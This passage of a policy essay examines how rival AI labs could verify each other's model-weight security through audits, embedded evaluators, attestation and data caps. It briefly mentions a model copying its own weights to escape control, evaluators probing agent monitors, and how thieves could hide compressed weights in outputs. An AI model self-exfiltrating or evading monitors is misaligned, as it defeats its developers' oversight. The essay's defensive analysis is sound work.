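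Companies probably watch their weight storage more closely than test transcripts or vendors' chats, so they may be better at noticing stolen weights than they were at noticing these failures. But a theft could also be harder to notice, because a thief would try to hide it and nobody was hiding the missing filters.

Labs also may not disclose incidents promptly or fully, if at all. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year. After Anthropic disclosed the July incidents, US congressman Greg Casar sent the company questions about them. In a follow-up letter in September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered most of the questions or released the logs he had asked for. A competitor would have even less leverage. Companies do tell each other some things privately. Anthropic (2026) said in its September threat report that it had shared intelligence about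 hackers' misuse of Claude with industry partners where appropriate. But a company has much less reason to tell competitors that it has lost its own weights.

How much outsiders can infer from the absence of reported thefts also depends on who the thief would be. Someone who steals weights to publish them reveals the theft. If 80 percent of such thefts became public, hearing of none would lower an estimated 20 percent chance that one had occurred to just under 5 percent. An intelligence service would keep the theft secret and run the model where outsiders couldn't see it. The absence of news should therefore reassure a lab somewhat if it worries about amateurs downloading a leaked model, but very little if it worries about foreign states.

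The absence of a reported theft is the weakest evidence that a rival's weights are secure when the model is new. A company that finished training a model last month might not yet have noticed a theft, let alone investigated and announced it, even if it is honest and vigilant.

### Public ratings and expert estimates

The most prominent public rating of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

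None of the 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its weights. The institute says it can't assess this because companies rarely disclose the information, so it looks instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. The nearest indicator, on risk treatment, covers containment, but it belongs to a domain that evaluates companies' published safety frameworks, so a company could earn a good grade there by describing its plans well.

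The evidence runs up to June 3, 2026 and consists of public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of 35 questions. Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) answered the survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, using their own judgment about which indicators mattered most. The benchmarks test how models respond to harmful requests and similar prompts, but nobody tested the companies' networks. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

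A lab that used the index to compare rivals' weight security would therefore be misreading it. The overall grades are only loosely connected to weight security. They may reflect how seriously a company takes safety, and one that takes it seriously may also spend more on guarding its weights. The institute also warns that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* directly estimates the security of frontier AI companies at roughly RAND's SL3. It notes that Anthropic already uses one SL4 measure, a rule that only approved programs may run. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does so in its network, while SL4 requires hardware limits. The estimate is reasonable as a rough guess, but SL3 requires stopping insiders who have access to weight systems, which Anthropic doesn't claim to do. The essay also gives one level for the whole industry,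 so a lab can't use it to tell which of its rivals is weaker.

### Leaks, former staff and hiring

Employees can judge a company's security in a way that outsiders can't, by considering how they would steal the weights themselves, and some have spoken publicly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said afterwards that he had warned colleagues and the board that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing weights or key secrets. OpenAI disputed his description. Such testimony should be taken seriously because it comes from insiders, but former employees may have grievances, may have seen only part of the system, and can't describe what the company has changed since they left.

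The absence of such testimony is also weak evidence, because departing staff often sign confidentiality agreements and some companies discourage criticism more directly. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticize a former employer.

Leaked documents can be more specific. The details from the Mercor breach were accurate enough to help strangers find Mythos Preview, so a competitor would also have learned something true about Anthropic's habits from them. But leaks happen by chance, and the information goes out of date. A competitor that seeks out or uses leaked documents may also break trade-secret law.

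An employee hired from a rival lab may know exactly how the rival guards its weights but usually has a legal duty not to tell. Companies do sue over such moves. In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A lab can lawfully ask job candidates about their general skills, but asking how a former employer stores its weights is a serious risk.

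Job advertisements are safer to use but harder to interpret. If a rival advertises for someone to build an insider-threat program, it may have no program, or it may be expanding a good one. A long run of advertisements for hardware security specialists would suggest that the company is investing in hardware security, but wouldn't show whether the resulting defenses work or cover the machines that hold the weights.

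A lab can't fill these gaps by testing a rival's defenses without permission. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally makes it a crime to access someone else's computers without authorization, and many other countries have similar laws. Some companies run bug bounties, which allow outsiders to look for flaws within stated limits and pay them for what they find. But a company can exclude its weight storage and require the finders to keep their findings confidential. A lab that broke in anyway would learn only about a weakness that existed at the time, and it couldn't publish the finding without admitting how it got it.

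## What can certificates, outside assessors and audits establish?

A developer can let outsiders see what it won't publish. It can pay an accounting firm to check its controls, hire security testers to try to break in, or give a research group desks in its offices and logins to its systems. These outsiders can learn far more than a rival could. But the rival learns only what the developer lets them publish, and by December 2026 very little of what they had published concerned model weights.

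### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, two information security checks that business customers routinely ask for. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular day. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

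The company largely decides what the auditor examines, because its managers write the description of the system and choose the controls they will rely on. OpenAI, for example, has described its SOC 2 report as covering its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. That scope suits customers who want to know whether their data is safe, but it could exclude a research cluster holding an unreleased model. A company may also leave out its cloud provider's controls and refer readers to the provider's own report. If Anthropic did this, its report would not cover the machines at the center of Habryka's dispute with the company.

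Auditors test samples, so they can miss rare failures. If a company granted access to sensitive systems 500 times in a year and ten of those grants broke its rules, an auditor who checked 25 grants at random would have about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten. That is tolerable for most business purposes, because the auditor is looking for habitual failure, but an insider who wants to copy the weights may need only one improper grant.

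A full Type II report would be useful to a rival because it lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found. However, the accountants' rules restrict it to the company, its customers and others who know enough to interpret it, and companies usually require a confidentiality agreement. The public gets at most a short version without the test results. An auditor can give a favorable opinion despite some exceptions, so a rival that knows only that a company passed can't tell whether the auditor found any.

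ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company sets the scope, assesses its own risks, decides which ones to accept, and justifies leaving out any of the standard's 93 controls. An accredited firm then audits the arrangements, returns every year, and recertifies the company after three years. The certificate gives the scope in a sentence or two, but the list of chosen controls usually stays private. A company could decide that stopping a foreign intelligence service is too expensive, record that decision properly, and still be certified.

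Neither scheme grades a company by which attackers it can stop. Microsoft's cloud email service had both certificates when Chinese state hackers broke into it in 2023 and read the mail of senior US officials. The hackers used a signing key from 2016 that Microsoft should have retired. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable, and noted that the State Department had spotted it before Microsoft did. It would be alarming if a large lab lacked these certificates, but a rival should treat them only as evidence that basic security practices are in place, which matters mostly at the bottom of RAND's scale.

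### Penetration tests and red-team exercises

In a penetration test, a company hires people to look for ways into its systems within agreed limits. A red-team exercise usually has a specific goal, such as copying a protected file, and the staff who watch for intruders often don't know about it. Both test the defenses themselves, so they can uncover a forgotten server or a careless administrator that a review of documents would miss.

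A successful attack by hired testers proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much harder to interpret because the testers are usually far weaker than the attackers a lab fears most. Four testers working for three weeks put in 12 person-weeks. RAND's SL4 attacker, a standard operation by a leading state, has 100 people for a year, or more than 400 times as much labor. Testers are also generally not allowed to bribe employees, threaten their families or tamper with a cloud provider's hardware, all of which a state could try.

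Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival's defenses would fail against a certain attacker. The rival hires testers, who fail. If the attacker is a criminal group with about the testers' skill and time, the testers would have had perhaps an 80 percent chance of getting through defenses that were weak enough for the group to beat. The estimate falls to (0.50 × 0.20) ÷ (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 1), or about 17 percent. If the attacker is a state, the testers might have got through vulnerable defenses only 20 percent of the time, and the estimate falls only to 44 percent. (Both calculations assume that the testers never beat defenses that would have stopped the attacker.)

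A rival would therefore need to know who the testers were, how long they had, where they started, what they were trying to reach and what was off limits, but developers rarely disclose these details.

In a published 2026 exercise, a staff member of the nonprofit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal security systems and the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That is very little effort by RAND's standards, which suggests that a larger team would have found more. The vulnerabilities don't show that anyone could have reached the weights, and Anthropic has presumably fixed at least some of them since.

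### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent auditors to use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims, and to examine whole companies as well as individual products. The audits would cover four kinds of risk, including model theft. Several of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would probably get more work under such a system. That is a reason to examine their optimism about timing and cost carefully, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

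The reason for auditing whole companies applies directly to weights. A developer may protect its public service very well while leaving its weight storage comparatively exposed. It may also have copies that an audit of its main product would miss, such as custom weights in a data center that a customer controls. An auditor who assessed the product correctly could therefore still badly misjudge the chance of theft.

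Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be. The table's column on weights applies their general descriptions to weight security.

| Level | Access and duration | Rough cost | What the auditor could say about weights | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to one system, some internal information, written statements by the company; weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Whether written policies have glaring gaps; little about storage | Already |
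| AAL-2, moderate | Safety and security documents, past incidents, staff interviews; months at least | $1 million or more | Whether basic controls work in the areas sampled; whether the company knows of a theft, if it is honest | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Authority to examine any system or decision, continuous monitoring; several years | Several million a year | Whether the important controls work across the company | Perhaps early 2027 |
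| AAL-4, very high | Surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs, tests on hardware, several independent teams; continuous | Several million a year | The same, even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | Perhaps late 2027 |

The estimates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. For now the paper recommends that every frontier developer undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the few most advanced companies soon move up to AAL-2. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements mostly at face value, so a rival would learn little more about weight security than it could from the company's own reports. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and could catch a company that neglects the controls it advertises. But the auditor would still have to assume that the parts it sampled were typical and that nobody was deliberately misleading it.

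Assurance levels are easily confused with RAND's security levels. An AAL-4 audit might establish with great confidence that a developer has reached only SL2. An excellent security program might have had only an AAL-1 audit, which would give outsiders little reason to believe it was excellent. Even an AAL-4 audit couldn't settle whether a company would withstand a top-priority state operation, since the auditors wouldn't know some of the attacker's methods.

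An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review of security once or twice a year, extra reviews after events such as releases and incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They also suggest that a finding should expire when its assumptions no longer hold.

If a company refuses an auditor access without a good reason, the paper recommends that the auditor count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. Reporting the refusal could help a rival judge the company's security even if the details stayed secret. For example, a statement that the company would not let auditors inspect two of its five sites would give thieves little help.

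### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

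In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators whose role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". That could cover weight security, since Anthropic has promised to guard its weights. But the work METR published in October and November was about other things, mainly misaligned models and how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research.

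How much a rival could learn from a future METR review of weight security would depend heavily on the redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid disclosing information that could speed up rival AI developers. In a review of weight security, Anthropic would also have to worry about disclosing details that could help thieves.

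The chair of a UK parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 and refused to provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. A competitor is unlikely to get more information than the committee did.

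METR can at least tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. But these terms are recent, and before the October announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto it, although Anthropic made no redactions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post. A rival should therefore check the terms of an assessment before relying on its conclusions.

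Some critics think the assessors are too close to the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

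The objection about authority is right, since Anthropic invited METR and could presumably ask it to leave. But METR's record on independence is better than Gyges' argument suggests. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's weaker models automating research. Most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model, so, as METR noted, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its size, wording and other problems, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

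METR wrote publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the report and published reviews of both the original and the planned changes.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

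An outside reviewer can therefore reject a developer's reasoning and say so, even when the developer has provided the evidence. But METR's February review didn't cover the security controls in the same Risk Report, so a rival can't apply its verdict to them. In a similar review of those controls, reviewers might ask whether the limit on outgoing data applies at every site, how many people can override it, and when anyone last tried to bypass it.

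Auditing weight security would in some ways be easier than auditing misalignment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies don't make standardized claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify. For weight security, RAND has published lists of controls, and an engineer with access can check whether a control is in place. But there is still no reliable way to estimate the chance of theft from a list of working controls.

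### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that access under the pilot appeared much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

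The assessors are mostly studying whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether anyone would notice if they didn't. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. Mowshowitz's post on the thezvi blog, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes OpenAI's plans for the others. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and expects to test the company's monitoring systems. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

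This work bears on one kind of weight theft, in which a model tries to copy its own weights to escape its developer's control. Assessors who found such an attempt, or a monitor that would have missed it, would learn something important about security. But they aren't looking for foreign hackers or dishonest employees, so even a glowing report from all four would not address a rival's main worries about theft.

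Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. The review doesn't cover weight security, and its terms would limit a rival's use of the findings even if it did. OpenAI decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the ones most worth stealing. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

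The agreements include some good safeguards. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, and will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down and how those refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo Research has accepted a stricter rule on conversations with employees. It can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Under a similar rule in a weight-security review, readers would get either a formal statement from the company or a report that it had declined to give one, which would also be informative.

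### What government institutes check

Anthropic and OpenAI also work with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both mainly test what models can do and how well their safeguards hold up, but they also find security flaws. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US center had found two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of a session. Such flaws expose the user's accounts, but fixing them doesn't protect the model's weights.

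Government experts would be well placed to go further, because they can draw on classified knowledge of how foreign states attack. For the same reason, they could probably publish little of what they found.

| Assessment | Does it cover weight security? | Who can withhold findings? | Can a rival rely on it for weight security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | It could; the autumn 2026 reports are about other risks | Anthropic, within set categories | Not yet |
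| Apollo Research and METR at OpenAI | Only as far as a model might steal or leak its own weights | OpenAI, for confidential information | Not for theft by people |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | OpenAI; nothing on internal-only models | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No | OpenAI, for confidential information | No |
| UK and US government institutes | Not the main subject of their published tests | Governments and developers | No |

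### Compulsory checks

Everything described so far depends on a developer's consent. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will partly change that. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years after Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready.

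Whether the audits help a rival will depend on what the auditors measure and publish. If they only check that a company follows its own framework, a company with vague promises will find it easier to pass, so companies would have a reason to promise less. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI has every control its framework lists without deciding whether a criminal syndicate could steal the weights. Anthropic has said which attackers it means to stop, so an auditor could find that it fails to stop them.

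Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier lab. The government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The proposal is mainly about keeping humans in control of AI that improves itself. But a lab that skipped the wait by stealing another lab's model would defeat much of the rule's purpose, so evaluators would also have good reason to check how well labs protect their weights.

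Unlike voluntary programs, compulsory evaluators could hold every lab to the same standard. A public finding could be short and still be useful to rivals. It would list the models and number of sites covered, the date, the strongest kind of attacker tested, how many people tried to take the weights and for how long, and whether a search of the logs had found signs of an earlier theft. It could omit the servers' location and the design of the defenses. No developer has published anything like this about its weights.

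The law would also have to settle who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to disclose their financial ties and people to wait before moving between labs and auditors. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Anthropic has said that by December 15 it will propose how governments could support evaluators inside labs, including with their funding and independence.

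### Could auditors make theft easier?

Giving outsiders access to a lab gives spies more people to recruit and more networks to break into. For example, METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and run up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

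An auditor of weight security would also write down where the defenses are weak, and that list would be very useful to anyone trying to steal the weights.

Brundage and colleagues borrow several methods from other industries that have dealt with similar problems. Auditors can work in the company's offices on computers that the company monitors. The company can show its most sensitive documents to only a few members of the audit team, who may not take copies away, as happens when one company considers buying another. Different auditors can examine different parts of the business, so that no outsider sees all of it. Contracts can make an auditor liable for a leak, and a professional body can bar someone who mishandles secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI already provide their assessors with devices and workspace, and OpenAI screens Transluce's staff before they start.

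A company that supplies the computers its auditors use can see what they are looking at, which could help it prepare for their next question. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the company can't observe, which are technically harder to build. The software group OpenMined has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using chips that keep both sides' data private, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

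An auditor can check how well a lab guards its weights without being able to read them. Testers can try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size, stored behind the same defenses. Other auditors can inspect access records and network settings on the lab's premises and leave with only their conclusions. Some of RAND's experts advised keeping the number of people with permission to copy the weights in the low tens, and six auditors would be a serious addition to a group that small. Giving them access to the logs instead adds much less risk, and they might find an employee who shouldn't have had access to the weights.

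## Could rival labs prove their security to each other?

The details that would help two labs convince each other that their weights are secure would also help a thief. They include where the weights are, who can override a control and which weaknesses remain. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI developers support, makes a similar point about outside reviews of safeguards, where detailed documents "could enable exploitation". Some of the details are also trade secrets. For example, a competitor could estimate a model's size from the size of its weight file.

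A lab that receives details of a rival's security could use them to steal the rival's model weights, and Anthropic's own list of attackers includes corporate spies. Even an honest lab would have to guard the rival's secrets as well as its own, and a spy who broke in could learn how both labs are protected. The labs therefore need a way to prove their security to each other while revealing as little as possible about it.

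### Sharing information directly

The Frontier Model Forum already runs an information exchange between competitors. In March 2025 its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to gain access to models, and dangerous capabilities. If Google caught hackers trying to reach its weights, it could warn the other five about the hackers' methods. But the agreement is voluntary, so Google could choose not to tell them if the hackers succeeded.

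The agreement also limits what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving threat detection and preparing for incidents. Members may use the information to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but judging another member's protections isn't on the list. They may also use it to inform internal policies directly related to safety and security. Applying that to release policy would be a broad reading of an agreement meant to help members defend themselves, though a lab might argue for it.

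The forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete security improvements, but it gives no figures. It also warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. If members used the exchange to grade each other, they would probably share less, and everyone's defenses could suffer.

Some of the rivals a lab might worry about most, including xAI and DeepSeek, aren't members of the forum, though it plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

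### What competition law allows

Competition law restricts what rivals can tell each other, because companies can use shared information to coordinate prices or hold back products. Neither US nor EU law has a general exception for AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum designed its information exchange to comply with antitrust law, and says uncertainty about what companies may share can undermine such efforts.

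Technical information about attacks is among the safest things for rivals to exchange under antitrust law, because it helps each company defend itself and needn't reveal prices, customers or launch dates. In 2014 the US competition agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted companies that exchange threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The act's original term ended in September 2025 and Congress has since extended it only for short periods, so a lab would need to check that the exemption still applies. A description of a lab's controls might count as a defensive measure, but it is less clear that a judgment of whether those controls are good enough would.

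Labs take a much bigger antitrust risk if they discuss release dates or the abilities of unreleased models. An agreement that neither lab will release a model until both meet a security standard might protect the public, but it is also an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell. It would be safer for each lab to learn the other's security result and then decide alone whether to release. Even a shared standard could raise antitrust problems if the largest labs wrote it and smaller developers couldn't afford to meet it.

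In 2023 Anthropic asked US regulators which kinds of safety collaboration antitrust law permits. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but labs with a specific plan can still ask the Justice Department whether it would expect to challenge that plan. Congress could also write a narrow exemption modeled on the 2015 act, covering the results of weight-security checks but not prices, launch plans or joint decisions about releases. That would be enough for verification, though a joint pause would need a much broader exemption.

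### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put a developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed against the people they worked for. The Claude models were good at putting the developer's instructions first but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In the tests for made-up facts, they refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions.

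These findings are useful, and OpenAI was willing to publish some that favored its competitor. But the tests didn't cover weight security. The closest one checked whether a model could keep a password secret, which both Claude models and o3 did perfectly. The password was in the text given to the model, so the result has no bearing on whether a hacker could copy the model's weights.

Labs can share access to a model's behavior fairly easily because they already sell it. OpenAI tested Anthropic's models through the public API and mainly needed Anthropic to relax some safeguards. To test weight security, a lab would have to let a competitor's staff attack its internal network, and if they succeeded, they would know how to steal the model.

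According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month that the results came out. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Two labs that can have a dispute over access to a public product are unlikely to give each other access to their weight storage. Instead, each lab could write the security tests it would find convincing and have an outside firm run them on the other lab.

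### An inspector who reports only pass or fail

An outside inspector could examine both labs and tell each one only whether the other meets a standard both have agreed on. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose could do this if both labs trusted the same one.

The labs would first need a standard, and RAND didn't write its lists of controls as one. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the advantage that OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to it, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. But it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so every lab would fail a test based on it now, and the results wouldn't show which labs are weaker. For now, a standard for protecting against criminal groups and dishonest employees would be more informative.

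Publishing the results could help a thief, because a failure shows which lab to attack. The inspector could avoid this by telling each lab its own result in private and announcing only whether both passed. If Lab A passes and Lab B fails, the public learns that at least one of them is weak, but not which one. Lab A knows it passed, so it can work out that Lab B failed. Lab B can't tell how Lab A did, which gives it a reason to improve before the next inspection. Labs would learn less about each other in a larger group. Among five labs, one that passed would learn only that at least one of the other four had failed.

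How much should a pass reassure a rival? Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its competitor meets the standard. It also thinks the competitor has a 2 percent chance of losing its weights this year if it does, and a 15 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall estimate is 8.5 percent. Now an inspector passes the competitor. If this inspector passes 95 percent of the labs that meet the standard and mistakenly passes 20 percent of those that don't, the chance that the competitor really meets it rises to

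(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.475 ÷ 0.575, or about 83 percent.

The estimated chance of theft falls to about 4.3 percent. A single word from the inspector has halved the estimate without revealing a single control. (All the inputs are invented, and a real lab would have trouble choosing them.)

### Remote attestation

Hardware can take over part of the inspector's job. Some processors can run software in a protected area of memory that stays encrypted, so that even the operator of the machine can't read it. This is called confidential computing. Remote attestation lets someone far away check what is running in the protected area before trusting it with anything secret. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a version for AI models, which works roughly like this:

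1. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software by computing a short fingerprint of it. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The manufacturer vouches for that key.
3. The distant party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of software it trusts.
4. If both are in order, the distant party sends the encrypted model and the key that unlocks it, and the machine decrypts the model inside the protected area.

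Confidential computing already works on the chips that labs use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much it slows a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips and an Intel processor. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed when answering users, while a badly configured one lost 30 to 40 percent. Training was 10 to 13 percent slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting small slowdowns, but their test was fair because they compared the same machine with the protection on and off. They didn't test whether the protection would stop an attacker.

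Normally the owner of the weights does the checking, to make sure a cloud provider's machine is safe to use. A rival would need copies of the signed statements and would have to know what the fingerprints stand for. A fingerprint can match an approved program even if that program leaks the weights. Somebody has to read the program's source code and confirm that it produces the fingerprint, and a lab would much rather show its code to an inspector than to a competitor.

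If all of this works, the rival knows that one machine started up with software that someone has checked. The rival still has to trust the people who approve new software. An engineer with that authority could approve a version that copies the weights, and the attestation would still be valid. A lab could reduce this danger by requiring several people, perhaps including the inspector, to sign each version, though this would slow updates.

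The rival also has to trust the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that people with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge valid attestations. Intel and AMD consider this attack outside what their products are meant to stop. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data center's guards, but it is a serious problem between rivals because the company making the claim, or its cloud provider, controls the building. The attestation would be much more convincing if an inspector had sealed the machines.

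*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that attestation of AI chips still needs research and development before regulators could depend on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more optimistic view of a related task, proving that a developer tested the same model it later deployed, and says this might take one to four years. It leaves open whether existing chips could be made secure enough.

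Cryptography offers a way to avoid trusting the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs, which here would be the weights. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, even for models the size of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. At 500 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would need almost two days. The proof would also show only that a certain model produced the answer, not whether anyone had stolen the model.

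### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data is easier to explain to a rival than most defenses. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, however clever the attack.

The cap has to leave room for answers to users, though, and a thief who controls the servers can hide pieces of the weights in those answers. If the weights fill one terabyte and the servers send out one terabyte a day, a thief who could use all of that traffic would need one day. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose having a separate, trusted machine recompute answers to check that they match what the model would have written. In their tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, this left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to hide data in, which would lengthen the theft to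 more than 200 days.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief could shrink the weights 16-fold or more before sending them, so a lab also has to base its cap on their compressed size. The table applies these figures to the one-terabyte model. It also shows a much tighter cap, assuming the checks would work equally well under it.

| Cap on outgoing data | Output checks? | Time to steal the full file (1,000 GB) | Time to steal a compressed file (62.5 GB) |
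|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB a day | No | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| 1,000 GB a day | Yes | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| 10 GB a day | No | 100 days | 6 days |
| 10 GB a day | Yes | 55 years | 3.4 years |

The tight cap wouldn't suit a popular product. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, 10 gigabytes is enough for only about 330,000 people. The cap would be far more practical for a model that a lab keeps for its own researchers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers before sending them, which would allow a stricter cap because text generally compresses better than weights do.

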